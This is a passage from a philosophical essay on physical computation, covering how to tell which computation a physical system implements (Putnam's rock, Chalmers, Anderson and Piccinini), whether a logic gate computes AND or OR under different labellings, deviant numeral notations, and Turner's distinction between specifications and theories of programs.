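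His four-segment construction violates this ban, but the temperature version can comply with it. Suppose that at dawn someone announces that even temperatures count as 0 and odd ones as 1, and that she will look at the rock every ten minutes. She predicts 0101. If the morning is sunny and the rock happens to warm by one degree every ten minutes, she is right, and she has followed Copeland's order. If the morning is cloudy and the rock stays at the same even temperature, she observes 0000 and is wrong. So the ban makes her claim falsifiable, but the claim still holds on a sunny morning.

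A rule against choosing the computation before the physical states would also exclude engineers, who begin with a computation and then look for physical states to carry it, as Putnam does. But engineers have to build something that keeps to the mapping, and they often fail. Putnam's procedure seems wrong because he may adjust the mapping until failure is impossible. To exclude this by a condition on the mapping itself, however it was constructed, we need to consider what the system would have done in other circumstances.

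### Chalmers's counterfactual condition

Under the simple mapping account, "whenever the rock is in state a, it goes into state b" is true if that is what happened during the period, even by chance. Chalmers also requires that if the system were in a state that maps to A, however it got there, it would go into a state that maps to whatever follows A. Copeland made a similar demand.

Putnam's rock fails this condition in two ways. First, its groupings describe one run in one set of surroundings, and slightly different weather might have pushed the rock into total states that belong to none of the four sets. Second, its groupings leave out transitions that the run does not include. In the last row of the table, nothing counts as B, so nothing about the rock makes it true that if it were in B it would stay there. Chalmers says that Putnam has matched only a trace of the automaton, the record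 of a single run, and that many different automata can produce the same trace.

The warming rock also fails because, as the encyclopedia notes, a rock at temperature T may or may not go on to T+1, depending on the time of day. Philosophers who require the earlier physical state to cause the later one reach the same conclusion, since the sun, rather than the rock's being at T, causes the warming.

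Chalmers then showed that this condition isn't enough. Suppose that a system contains a clock, meaning a part that reliably passes through a series of different states whatever its surroundings do. Suppose that it also contains a dial, a part with many positions that stays wherever someone puts it. Any such system implements every automaton without inputs. Take an automaton with four states, in which A and B alternate and so do C and D:

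| | Tick 1 | Tick 2 | Tick 3 | Tick 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | C | D |

Suppose the dial is at 1, so the system only ever goes through A and B. If it had been in C instead, say at tick 3 with the dial at 2, the clock would have moved to tick 4 and the dial would have stayed at 2, which counts as D. The same reasoning applies to every entry, provided the clock never runs out of new states. All the counterfactuals are therefore true, even though the system does nothing except tick.

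A rock with a watch strapped to it and a movable pointer would therefore meet the criterion. For automata with inputs, a complete record of past inputs can serve as the clock. With a dial and a tape recorder, the machine that always outputs 0 would implement the prime-checker after all. Chalmers calls this result quite counterintuitive.

### Requiring separate parts

He argues that these automata are too simple because their states have no parts. He replaces them with combinatorial state automata, in which a state is a list of components, like the contents of a row of memory cells. To implement one, a system needs a separate physical region for each component. The regions must also affect one another as the automaton's rules require, for every combination of values, including those that never occur.

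A small example of our own shows what this excludes. Consider two memory cells that swap their contents at every step, so that (x, y) becomes (y, x). Let the left half of the rock carry x and the right half carry y, with even temperatures as 0 and odd ones as 1. The sun warms both halves by one degree per step. If the left half starts at an even temperature and the right half at an odd one, the rock goes through

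(0, 1) → (1, 0) → (0, 1) → (1, 0),

exactly as the swapping machine would. If both halves had started at even temperatures, however, the rock would have gone from (0, 0) to (1, 1), whereas swapping two zeros leaves two zeros.

No other grouping of temperatures can fix this. Suppose the left half is at temperature L. Its next state must match the right half's current state, whether that is 0 or 1. But if we ignore the little heat that passes between the halves, the left half goes to L+1 in both cases, and L+1 cannot count as both 0 and 1. Putting a clock in each half would not help, because a clock by definition is unaffected by what is next to it.

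Chalmers found a gap in his own condition. A false implementation can still satisfy it if every component records the states of all the components at every step. With three components, the records triple in length at each step. After 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length, and the system would be larger than the known universe. Chalmers thinks such systems are probably physically impossible but would still like to exclude them, perhaps by requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, though he leaves the details open.

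He concludes that whether a system implements a given automaton is an objective matter. An observer can choose which automaton to talk about, since every system implements a trivial one with a single state and most implement several. This amounts to limited pancomputationalism, the view that everything computes something, though very few things compute anything complicated.

### The robust mapping account

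Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini reject limited pancomputationalism too. *Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation* summarises their 2024 book, *The Physical Signature of Computation*, which presents their alternative. As in Chalmers's account, physical states of subsystems must correspond to each value of each computational variable, and physical transitions must correspond to the computational ones. They add a condition called physical-computational equivalence, which requires each physical state to carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the computational state to which it maps.

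Suppose the rock's run has four equally likely steps and we want to know which one it has reached. If we learn that the label is 0, two steps remain possible, so we have gained one bit of information. If we learn instead that the temperature is T+2, only one step remains possible, so we have gained two bits. The temperature gives us more information than the label, so the rock fails. In an ordinary memory cell, by contrast, 4.9 volts and 5.1 volts both count as 1, and learning which of the two it was would normally tell an engineer nothing more about the program's progress.

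Kersten (2026), reviewing the book in *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*, reports that Anderson and Piccinini use the same condition against a construction inspired by Chalmers's. The condition would work against the clock and dial because the clock reading gives the exact number of the tick, while the label A shows only that the number is odd and the dial is at 1.

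If Putnam is right that no open system repeats a total state, a laptop doesn't repeat one either. The exact microscopic state of its chip would then also show how far a run had got, so if we applied the condition to total states, the laptop would fail along with the rock. The condition therefore has to concern a narrower set of physical quantities, such as the voltages of particular cells, which the reference to subsystems seems to allow. Physicists can describe those quantities without mentioning what the laptop is for, but someone still has to pick them out, and an engineer does this quickly because she knows how people build laptops.

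Kersten describes another criterion, that an agent can use the system for a computational purpose. Anderson and Piccinini call a computational description strong if it meets this criterion and all the others, robust if it meets all but this one, and weak if it lacks the equivalence of information. Since a robust description is enough for physical computation, a system could compute even if no one could use it. To explain cognition, Anderson and Piccinini add teleological function to the account, meaning what a part is there to do. This brings back a kind of purpose, but not necessarily anyone's intent, as the example of the heart shows.

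### What the conditions cost

Sprevak wants an account of implementation to be clear, to block results like Putnam's, and to avoid mental terms such as beliefs and interests. He thinks it is fairly easy to achieve any two of these together but hard to achieve all three. For example, we could exclude the rock by saying that nobody has any interest in its labels, but then whether something computes would depend on minds.

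Another option is to leave implementation undefined. *Computational Implementation* (2016) treats it as a primitive concept, on the grounds that most philosophically interesting concepts, such as cause and knowledge, resist definition in other terms. This avoids defining computation by reference to purposes, but it leaves the finder of the box without a test to apply. Sprevak thinks implementation is too obscure to serve as a basic concept.

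He mainly criticises Chalmers for requiring separate regions, which aren't necessary because a device could carry different components on different frequencies in the same place, as radio does. Some early computers stored data as pulses that travelled through the same tube of mercury and differed only in their timing. Chalmers himself had mentioned that modern computers move data around in memory while a program runs.

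Sprevak also argues that separate regions aren't enough. He says we can divide the rock into neighbouring regions, each of which implements any automaton we like by Putnam's theorem, and treat the borders between them as inputs and outputs. He says this is not hard to extend to what would have happened in other circumstances, but he doesn't show how. The example of the two halves gives some reason for doubt, since the left half would have to respond correctly to the right half, and relabelling can't make it do so.

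The objection about necessity seems stronger. If parts can be independent without occupying different places, we need another definition of independence. Sprevak suggests that independence depends on what the physical features represent. If so, the finder could not settle which states are symbols before asking what they mean.

He also objects that Chalmers loses the distinction between data and control. A Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, keeps the data on its tape separate from the head states that control what happens to it, but Chalmers translates both into entries in one long list. This matters to anyone looking for a program inside a machine, because a box could satisfy the translated description even if nothing in its physical construction separated control from data.

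### Accepting all the mappings

Schweizer and Curtis-Trudel keep the simple mapping account and consider it harmless. Schweizer argues that Putnam's theorem threatens theories of the mind only if we also assume that implementing the right computation is enough to have a mind. Without this assumption, a bucket of water can implement whatever the brain implements, and it doesn't follow that the bucket has a mind.

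Schweizer thinks the restrictions belong to particular scientific projects. Scientists who want to explain how people hold conversations need a mapping that connects actual sentences to causal pathways in the brain and yields testable predictions. A bucket of water doesn't hold conversations, so they don't need such a mapping for it. He thinks computation is always something people ascribe for their own purposes, even to a desktop computer, but that whether the resulting predictions succeed is an objective matter.

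Curtis-Trudel makes implementation a relation between three things: a physical system, a computational model and a labelling scheme. The scheme sorts microscopic states into types and gives each type a label. In an analogy he borrows from the logician Gottlob Frege, a pile of playing cards is fifty-two if we count cards and one if we count packs. This doesn't make counting arbitrary, because the question we are asking determines what to count. Once we have chosen a labelling scheme, we still have to measure the physical system to find out what it computes. Engineers choose a scheme that groups voltages near zero together, and voltages around two or three volts together, because this helps them build reliable circuits out of standard parts.

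He says that even Putnam's rock supports predictions under a fixed labelling, since we can predict that it will be in A next if it is in B now. This seems too generous, because we need a record or a complete physical forecast of what the rock does in each segment to construct the labelling, so we learn nothing new from the labels. He does allow that some schemes let us predict more new situations than others, and by that measure Putnam's scheme does very badly.

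In *Who's Afraid of Unlimited Pancomputationalism?*, a commentary on the robust mapping account, Curtis-Trudel (2024) asks what we gain from a general line between systems that compute and systems that don't. The book compares unlimited pancomputationalism to the idea that a block of marble already is every sculpture someone could carve from it. In their reply, published with the commentary, Anderson and Piccinini say that a count of cards measures the pile relative to a way of dividing it up, while Putnam's groupings capture nothing about the structure or dynamics of the rock.

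Both sides would probably dismiss a labelling of the metal box made up for a single run, and both think that a labelling, once fixed, can turn out to be wrong. They disagree about why we may ignore the made-up labelling. For Anderson and Piccinini, it does not describe a computation that the box performs. For Curtis-Trudel, it may, but it answers a question that nobody has asked.

### Whether the limits mention a purpose

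The most demanding of these conditions concern what a system would do in other circumstances, which of its parts affect which, and how much a physical state reveals about the course of a run. None of them refers to anyone's purpose. They are enough to exclude the warming rock and Putnam's construction, although Chalmers's version still needs a better account of what makes parts independent. Someone who finds a box could discover that it contains parts that respond to one another like those of an adding circuit, without knowing who built it or why.

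This weakens premise 2 of the argument from semantics, that neither a program's text nor the physics of the machine running it fixes the program's semantics. Putnam's theorem suggests that physics rules out no computation, but only if any mapping from physical states to symbols is allowed. Under stricter conditions on the mapping, physics rules out nearly all computations.

A purpose may still guide the search. The finder will probably test the wires before the casing because she assumes somebody wanted to send signals through them. But whether the wires respond as a computation requires doesn't depend on what she assumes. Schweizer would object that without some purpose there is no reason to prefer the stricter conditions to the simple mapping account. That is a fair point about why we care which systems compute, but the conditions themselves still don't include a purpose.

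Suppose the box passes every test and its wires always settle near 0 or 5 volts. The finder can now say that the box has two symbols and describe how it turns some patterns of them into others, but she still doesn't know whether 5 volts means 1 or 0.

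## Choosing what the symbols mean

The choice between 1 and 0 matters even for a single component. Engineers build digital computers from logic gates, which are small circuits that each compute a function of truth values. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, describe a gate with two input wires and one output wire, each of which carries either 0.2–0.7 volts (low) or 1.0–1.5 volts (high). The output is high only when both inputs are high. The last two columns of the table show the two possible ways to translate each row into True (T) and False (F).

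| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high means True | If low means True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | F, F → F | T, T → T |
| low | high | low | F, T → F | T, F → T |
| high | low | low | T, F → F | F, T → T |
| high | high | high | T, T → T | F, F → F |

If high means True, the output is True only when both inputs are, so the gate computes AND. If low means True, the output is True when at least one input is, so the same gate computes OR. The electronic engineer Ralph Slutz gave essentially this example around 1950.

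This case differs from Putnam's rock because both readings hold in every row, including rows that may never come up in use, so the gate passes Chalmers's counterfactual test either way. The physical description also stays fixed. Fresco and colleagues treat the table of voltages as a scientific hypothesis that voltmeter readings could refute, and leave only the labels open. They think nothing about the gate favours one set of labels, so which function it computes is indeterminate.

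### How often relabelling makes a difference

AND and OR are duals, meaning that exchanging True and False throughout the table for one gives the table for the other. Some functions are their own duals, including NOT, which swaps the two values whichever way we label them, and a majority vote among three inputs. A circuit built entirely from self-dual parts has only one reading, because any combination of self-dual functions is self-dual.

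Fresco and colleagues show that, for functions of truth values, ambiguity increases as devices get bigger. The table for a function of n inputs has 2ⁿ rows, and each row has an opposite, in which every input is reversed. A self-dual function has to give opposite outputs in opposite rows, so filling in one row of each pair determines the other. With two inputs, we can choose freely in two of the four rows, so 4 of the 16 possible functions are self-dual. With five inputs, we can choose freely in 16 of the 32 rows, so only one function in 65,536 is self-dual.

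Numbers can be relabelled too. Suppose a device's output voltage is always the sum of its input voltages, so that 2 and 3 give 5. If x volts stands for the number x, the device adds. If x volts stands for 2ˣ, the same run turns 4 and 8 into 32, so the device multiplies. People multiplied this way for centuries with slide rules, which add lengths but have scales marked so that the total length reads as a product.

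### Grouping and labelling

Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, describes a device with three voltage ranges: low (0–3 volts), medium (4–6) and high (7–10). It outputs high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. To read it as a device with two symbols, someone has to group medium with either low or high, whereas in the gate with two voltage ranges only the labels were in doubt.

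| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If only high counts as 1 | If medium and high count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high | medium | medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high | low | medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| medium | high | medium | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| medium | medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| medium | low | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
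| low | high | medium | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low | medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

With 1 for True, the fourth column is the table for AND and the fifth is the table for OR. But the physics still rules out at least one grouping. Suppose 1 stands for both low and high, and 0 stands for medium. Two high inputs then give 1, while a high and a low input give 0. Both pairs of inputs are represented as 1 and 1, and no function can give two different outputs for the same inputs.

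Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir argue in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy* that philosophers have conflated two problems. Functional indeterminacy concerns how physical states are grouped into symbols, while interpretative indeterminacy concerns what each group stands for once the grouping is fixed. Shagrir's device is not the best illustration of the difference, because swapping labels could also turn its AND into an OR. The paper's example is a device that outputs high if exactly one input is high, low if both inputs are low, and medium otherwise. If only high counts as 1, the device computes exclusive OR, which is true when exactly one input is true. If medium and high both count as 1, it computes ordinary OR. Swapping labels can never turn exclusive OR into OR, so this ambiguity comes from the grouping alone.

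Connecting both devices to the same pair of inputs makes a more striking case. If only high counts as 1, the AND device gives the first digit of the inputs' sum in binary, and the exclusive-OR device gives the second. Two high inputs produce high and medium, or `10`, which is binary for two. If medium also counts as 1, both devices compute OR, so the pair no longer adds and the same outputs are read as `11`.

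A device can compute the same function under two groupings but have different inputs and outputs on a particular run. Shagrir describes another device, which outputs high if both inputs are high, low if at least one is low, and medium otherwise. It computes AND whether medium is grouped with low as 0 or with high as 1. But when both inputs are medium, it takes 0 and 0 to 0 under the first grouping and 1 and 1 to 1 under the second.

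Papayannopoulos and colleagues suggest that each kind of indeterminacy has an extreme form. Grouping physical states without restriction leads to Putnam's rock, and labelling without restriction allows notations in which simple machines solve problems that no machine could otherwise solve.

### Notations that do the work

A Turing machine works on strings of marks, so it computes a function of numbers only relative to a notation. In *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, Rescorla (2007) describes a machine that doubles a row of strokes. If n strokes stand for n, the machine computes 2n. Some textbooks let n + 1 strokes stand for n, so that zero is written as one stroke. With that notation, the same machine turns n + 1 strokes into 2n + 2 strokes, which stand for 2n + 1.

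These notations are harmless because a machine can convert one into the other. Others are not. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no Turing machine can tell, for every program, whether it eventually halts or runs forever. Number all the programs that take no input in some standard order. Then introduce a new notation, in which the programs that halt get the odd numerals in order and the rest get the even ones. If the first, fourth and fifth programs halt and the second and third don't, the notation starts like this:

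| Program's number | Does it halt? | New numeral |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | `1` |
| 2 | no | `2` |
| 3 | no | `4` |
| 4 | yes | `3` |
| 5 | yes | `5` |

The new numerals correspond one-to-one with the numbers. To "decide" whether a program halts, a machine only has to check whether the program's new numeral is odd. The machine works correctly, and Turing's theorem still holds for ordinary numerals. But nobody could use the machine to learn anything, because they would have to know whether a program halts before they could write down its new numeral. The interpreter contained the sorting procedure when the text `01` "sorted" a list, whereas here the notation contains the answers, which no procedure could produce in full.

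Copeland and Proudfoot (2003), in *Deviant Encodings and the Turing Definition of Computability*, describe several tricks of this sort, some in the input notation and some in the output notation. They conclude that anyone who uses Turing machines to define computable functions needs a way to exclude these tricks. Rescorla considers the rule that a numeral must stand for the same number as an input and as an output. Without this rule, every function from numbers to numbers is computable in some notation. The rule excludes some of these functions, but uncountably many that are not computable in ordinary notation are still computable in another notation that follows the rule.

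Stewart Shapiro proposed a stricter test. As *Relatively acceptable notation* (2022) puts it, a notation is acceptable if all recursive functions are computable in it. The recursive functions are the ones that Turing machines can compute in ordinary notation. It is enough to check the successor function, which adds one. In the new notation, adding one takes `1` to `2`, `2` to `4`, `4` to `3` and `3` to `5`. A machine that could do this for every numeral could count up from `1` to the numeral for any program and check whether that numeral was odd. This would solve the halting problem for programs numbered in the ordinary way, which is impossible, so the new notation fails the test.

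Conversely, if a machine can add one in some notation, it can count in that notation and in ordinary numerals side by side, and so translate any numeral from either into the other. Every function computable in one notation is therefore computable in the other.

Rescorla objects on philosophical grounds to restrictions like these. Turing's constraints concern only how a person with pencil and paper handles symbols, for example that she can recognise only finitely many at a glance. They don't restrict how the symbols relate to numbers, so they give no reason to reject a deviant notation. Rescorla thinks that to reject it, we have to demand that the relation between numerals and numbers be computable. Turing's account, which philosophers often treat as an analysis of what it means for a function of numbers to be computable, would then use the concept it was supposed to explain. Copeland and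 Proudfoot later defended Turing in *Deviant encodings and Turing's analysis of computability*, and Rescorla published a reply in 2012.

The successor test is not circular as a definition, since it mentions only what a machine does to strings and which number comes after which. Circularity becomes a risk when we ask why the test should use the successor function rather than, say, the function that tells us which programs halt. If we answer that we can compute the successor, we return to Rescorla's circle. *The dependence of computability on numerical notations* (2020) gives a different reason, that acceptable notations for numbers are the ones we can count with. The paper accepts that this makes computability relative to our interests and abilities.

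So the choice of what the symbols mean does depend on a purpose, but only the purpose of counting, whatever the program itself is for. Rescorla's circle matters much less to someone who finds a box and can already count than to someone who wants to define computability from scratch.

Passing the test doesn't make a notation neutral, though. Marvin Minsky studied machines that have only a few counters, which they can raise by one, lower by one and test for zero. A machine with two counters can't compute the square of n if its counter starts at n, but it can compute every computable function if the counter starts at 2ⁿ and the output is encoded the same way. A Turing machine could easily do this encoding, but the two-counter machine couldn't, so even a notation that passes the test can greatly extend what a weak machine can compute.

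Restricting the notation doesn't help with AND and OR, because swapping two labels is about the simplest translation there is, and any sensible restriction would allow it.

### Shagrir's argument that content decides

Shagrir thinks that the way to settle which computation a device performs is to look at what its states represent. He calls this the master argument for the semantic view of computation:

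1. A physical system may implement several automata at once.
2. When we classify systems by what they compute, we may count one of those automata in one context and another in a different context.
3. So something must determine which automaton counts in a given context.
4. That something is, at least in part, the content of the system's states.

His three-level devices establish the first step. For the second, he imagines that you and I both use machines to add. Mine is the pair of devices that can also be read as two OR gates, while yours can only add. We would surely say our machines are doing the same computation, and we wouldn't change our minds on learning that mine has another reading. But if I later used my machine for a task that needs two OR gates, we would no longer say it is computing the same thing as yours.

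For the fourth step, suppose that a sensor's low and medium outputs both represent apples and its high outputs represent oranges. Low and medium are then grouped together. If we move the sensor to surroundings where medium outputs represent oranges, medium is grouped with high, and the sensor computes something else, although nothing inside it has changed. Shagrir doesn't claim that every change of content has this effect, since the computation depends on which states share a content. If the low and medium outputs represented green and the high ones red, replacing green with apples and red with oranges would leave the computation the same.

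This settles which levels belong together but not which group counts as True. If low and medium mean apple and high means orange, the three-level device gives an orange output only when both inputs mean orange. It is an AND gate if orange counts as True and an OR gate if apple does. In some of his examples, Shagrir fixes the labels by letting the states represent the numbers 0 and 1, but then the content he appeals to is very close to the reading he wanted to establish.

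Shagrir's argument also depends on tasks, because its second step relies on our judging computations by what people or organisms do with them. My machine, for example, counts as an adder while I use it to add. He also needs the states to have content, but doesn't commit to a theory of where content comes from. If it comes from a machine's user, the user's purpose helps determine what the machine computes, but no purpose need be involved if a state can represent something simply because that thing reliably causes it. In an earlier statement of his position, *In defense of the semantic view of computation* (2018), Shagrir concludes that there may be no fact about which computation a system performs if its states have no content.

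### Refusing to choose

Joe Dewhurst rejects the second step. In his view, a device's physical table, including the voltages, specifies what it computes. The three-level device has three kinds of digit and transforms them as the first three columns of the table show, and we don't have to choose between AND and OR. He agrees with Shagrir that this choice would require content, but doesn't think it is a choice about computation. He still assumes that parts have functions, since he describes a mechanism partly by what its components do for the whole, but he needs no assumption about what the digits are for.

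Fresco and colleagues point out that if voltages are part of what a device computes, then an electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one compute different functions, and so do two electrical gates that run on different voltages. Since no two devices are physically identical, perhaps no two perform the same computation. Dewhurst admits this is a serious problem and suggests we could ask experts which physical differences matter for explaining a given phenomenon. But then whether two devices perform the same computation would depend on what we want to explain.

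Dimitri Coelho Mollo tries to avoid this by keeping the table but leaving out the voltages. Any device with three kinds of state that fit the same pattern performs the same computation, whatever it is made of. He assumes that such devices have the function of computing. On his account, a device with two levels and one with three can never be computationally equivalent, and he accepts this because the three-level device can do more. Shagrir objects that scientists explain things by saying that a system computes AND, or adds, regardless of how many further distinctions it could have made. If a factory made a batch of sensors that all worked by computing AND, and someone found that a few had a third voltage level, we would hardly conclude that those few had been computing something else.

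*Computational Individuation* raises a more drastic objection to accounts that identify digits by their place in a structure. It argues that if we can exchange 0 and 1 without changing the structure, they have the same place in it and are therefore the same digit, which is absurd. This objection doesn't affect Dewhurst's account, in which the digits are different voltages, but it does affect Coelho Mollo's, in which they are not.

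The objection seems to go wrong at its first step. In the gate with two ranges, the output is always low when the inputs disagree. Only the low range has this property, so the gate's structure distinguishes the two ranges even if we forget the voltages. If we exchange the ranges, we get a different table, and to restore the symmetry we would also have to exchange AND gates for OR gates throughout the circuit. The structure still leaves open which of two clearly different states to call True, but that is a much smaller gap.

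### Looking at the surroundings

Gualtiero Piccinini accepts that something outside a device may determine which computation it performs, but denies that this has to be content. In *Computing Mechanisms*, Piccinini (2007) defines a computing mechanism as one whose function is to generate output strings from input strings according to a general rule. A string here is a sequence of distinguishable states and doesn't have to mean anything. He relies on biologists and engineers to find out what the parts are for, and takes no position on what makes their statements about functions true. His account still has to assume that mechanisms have functions, partly so that a mechanism can compute wrongly, but it doesn't necessarily assume anyone's intentions.

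In later work, which Shagrir discusses at length, Piccinini suggests that we decide what a device computes by looking at what it is connected to. Suppose the three-level device drives an arm, which moves when the output is high and stays still when it is medium or low. Medium then counts as the same value as low, so the device computes AND. He thinks that in an organism we need to look only as far as the sense organs and muscles.

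Shagrir replies that the same problem can arise with the arm's movements. Suppose we find that medium outputs move the arm a little. We must then decide whether to group this small movement with the large one or with no movement. We might group it with no movement because the arm needs a large movement to reach the apples, but a small movement may reach small apples. Shagrir then considers a case in which content and movement support different groupings. Medium and high outputs both represent oranges, but only high outputs move the arm. He says we would use OR to explain how the device tells apples from oranges, even though grouping the outputs by movement gives AND.

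That seems right, but it doesn't show that content has priority. We would use AND to explain when the arm moves. The example has two things to explain and a suitable computation for each, and we have to choose between the two computations only if a device can have just one computational identity.

Fresco and colleagues don't insist on one, and their best evidence comes from locusts. A neurone in the locust's visual system responds to objects on a collision course, and its firing rate peaks when the object's image reaches a certain size on the retina. Fabrizio Gabbiani and other neuroscientists asked whether the neurone adds or multiplies signals about the object's angular size and speed. Sums did not fit the firing rates. Their evidence suggested that the branches carrying signals into the cell compress them roughly logarithmically, that the cell adds the results, and that the region that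 generates its output spikes then roughly reverses the compression. Adding the logarithms of two signals and then reversing the compression is equivalent to multiplying the signals.

The researchers settled this without asking what anything represents to the locust. But the spot where the signals meet only sums them. Whether this counts as adding or multiplying depends on the parts on either side, and with other connections the same spot could serve as an adder. Fresco and colleagues also concede that someone could question the labels for the neighbouring parts too, so we may only ever be able to say what one part computes given what its neighbours do.

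Another proposal appeals to facts about the environment. Shagrir notes in *On Egan's Conception of Computation* that one can relabel a device together with its sensors and arm, which is why Fresco, Artiga and Wolf look beyond them. They imagine a plankton with two light receptors. It drifts in full darkness, swims up when both receptors get bright light, and moves sideways in every other case. This is the three-level device again, with light as the input and movement as the output.

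Suppose evolution favoured this arrangement because food collects near the surface. Swimming up is then what matters, and the plankton does that only when both receptors get bright light, so its visual system computes AND. Suppose instead that evolution favoured it because moving at all in the light takes the plankton away from competitors. The relevant difference is then between moving and drifting, so the system computes OR. If evolution favoured it for both reasons, the system computes AND in one context and OR in the other. They look at these distant effects only if the inside of the organism and its nearest effects don't settle which function the system computes.

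Their account assumes purpose more openly than the others do, but this purpose, like the heart's, is not anyone's intention. A part is for whatever effects led natural selection to preserve it. Two physically identical organisms could therefore compute different things because they have different ancestors, which Fresco, Artiga and Wolf accept. Their account also covers only grouping. Natural selection may explain why medium belongs with high, but not which of the two groups is True. And only the people who built and bought the finder's box selected it, so its distant functions would probably depend on what those people wanted.

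### Egan and Shagrir on what content adds

The philosopher Frances Egan thinks a computational theory has two parts. One groups physical states into symbols, and the other assigns the symbols mathematical values such as numbers or truth values. She doesn't count what the symbols represent in the world, such as edges or apples, as part of the theory. She calls it a gloss, a commentary that connects the theory to what we want to explain.

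Shagrir put the AND/OR problem to her in a commentary on her book *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025). He takes a gate whose output is high when at least one input is high, and connects it to an arm with a pressure sensor on each side. In one set-up, a high input means pressure on that side, and the arm moves if either sensor detects pressure. In another, a low input means pressure, and the arm moves only if both sensors detect it.

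| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high means pressure | If low means pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | high | pressure on both sides, arm moves | no pressure, arm stays still |
| high | low | high | pressure on the left, arm moves | pressure on the right, arm stays still |
| low | high | high | pressure on the right, arm moves | pressure on the left, arm stays still |
| low | low | low | no pressure, arm stays still | pressure on both sides, arm moves |

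The gate is the same in both set-ups, but we would explain the arm's behaviour by OR in one and by AND in the other. Shagrir concludes that something outside the gate determines which explanation applies, and suggests that it is what the voltages represent. If Egan says instead that the labels are not part of the theory, then her mathematical values become a gloss too.

In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan answers that the difference is causal and lies in how the gate responds to each voltage and how pressure affects the sensors' voltages. She thinks these facts leave nothing indeterminate for an appeal to content to resolve. We can also say that a high voltage represents pressure, but this adds nothing to the explanation of why the arm moves.

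Egan seems right about the arm. An engineer who knew the wiring could predict every movement without using the word "represents". But the wiring doesn't determine the labels. In the set-up where either sensor moves the arm, we can say that it moves if there is pressure on the left or on the right, or that it stays still only if there is no pressure on the left and none on the right. The first description uses "or" and the second uses "and", but both are true in the same circumstances. Which of them the gate really computes makes no difference to anything the arm does.

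Egan's account also involves a purpose, but it is the theorist's. As Shagrir quotes her, mathematical content describes the causal organisation behind "the cognitive capacity to be explained", and the theorist has to decide which capacity that is. A theorist can choose to explain the arm's movement without supposing that anyone wanted the arm to move.

A modest form of premise 2 of the argument from semantics therefore holds for the finder of the box. The physics does not determine which voltage she should call True, and it may allow more than one way to group the voltages. She can still narrow the options by tracing the wires. Suppose she finds that each of two buttons raises the voltage on one wire, and that a motor runs only when both voltages are high. If she calls a pressed button True, as most engineers would, she has found an AND gate. She has relied on a convention, but one that assumes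 almost nothing about what the box is for. The table for AND is the same whether the builder wanted to keep both of the operator's hands on the buttons, and so away from the blade, whenever the motor ran, or had a two-player game in mind.

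## Deciding what the program was supposed to do

Suppose the finder of the slip has settled every question about language and meaning. She knows that in the program's language, dividing by 0 stops the run with an error, and she knows which numbers the numerals stand for. She can now work out by hand what the program computes. With inputs 12 and 18, it runs as follows.

| Stage | a | b | r |
|---|---|---|---|
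| After the first remainder | 12 | 18 | 12 |
| After one pass of the loop | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| After two passes | 12 | 6 | 0 |

Dividing 12 by 18 leaves a remainder of 12, so the first pass of the loop only swaps the two numbers. After the second pass r is 0, and the program outputs 6, the greatest common divisor.

With inputs 12 and 0, the program stops at the first step and outputs nothing, although the greatest common divisor is 12. It would do the same with 5 and 0. The finder now knows exactly what the program does with both pairs, but she still can't tell whether it has a bug.

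### One definition with two uses

Turner writes the definition of the greatest common divisor as a relation between three numbers, Gcd(a, b, z), which holds when z is the greatest common divisor of a and b. Let P(a, b, z) mean that the program outputs z when its inputs are a and b. The program agrees with the definition if

for all a, b and z: if P(a, b, z), then Gcd(a, b, z).

The crash on 12 and 0 doesn't violate this condition, because the condition restricts only the outputs that the program produces, and a crash produces none. A program that always crashed would satisfy it too. Computer scientists call this kind of condition partial correctness. To count the crash as a failure, we have to require an output as well, but we can't require one for every pair. Every number divides 0, so 0 and 0 have no greatest common divisor, and no output could be right. We can sensibly require the program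 to output the greatest common divisor whenever two numbers have one. The program violates this requirement with 12 and 0 but not with 0 and 0. Its text and semantics are the same whichever requirement we choose.

Suppose we choose the requirement that the program output the greatest common divisor of `a` and `b`. If someone treats it as a specification, the program has a bug and she should change the program, perhaps by adding a line at the start that outputs `a` whenever `b` is 0. If she treats it as a theory of a program she came across, the theory is false and she should change the theory, perhaps to say that the program outputs the greatest common divisor unless `b` is 0, in which case it stops with an error. The logical relation between the requirement and the program is the same in both cases. According to Turner, the cases differ in which of the two governs the other, and so in which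 must be changed when they disagree.

He compares this to the way one sentence can serve as an assertion, a question or a command. A notice that reads "The last person to leave locks the door" may describe what happens in an office or set a rule. If the last person leaves without locking the door, either the notice was false or that person broke the rule, and the wording doesn't determine which.

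The same statement can also begin as a theory and later serve as a specification. Turner describes developers who interview their clients, form a theory of what the clients need, and revise it until everyone agrees. They then treat the theory as the specification for the software. In a phrase he takes from Wittgenstein, an empirical proposition has "hardened into a rule". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people still revise specifications when a system would cost too much or break the laws of physics, or when the specification turns out not to express what the clients wanted. For example, a client who hears about the crash may say that nobody will ever enter 0.

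The finder can make the same switch if she wants to use the program for her own fractions, and the program then has a bug relative to her needs. If she says instead that the author made a mistake, she is now proposing a theory about the author, which may be false.

This is a problem for premise 1 of the argument from semantics, which holds that saying what a program is for says something about its behaviour, and that a program has behaviour only under a semantics. Suppose the author wrote on the back of the slip, in plain English, that the program was for putting fractions in lowest terms. The finder could learn this without knowing the programming language. She would need the semantics only to check whether the program did its job. Someone must have had a language in mind for the slip to be a program, but the purpose didn't come from the rules of that language.

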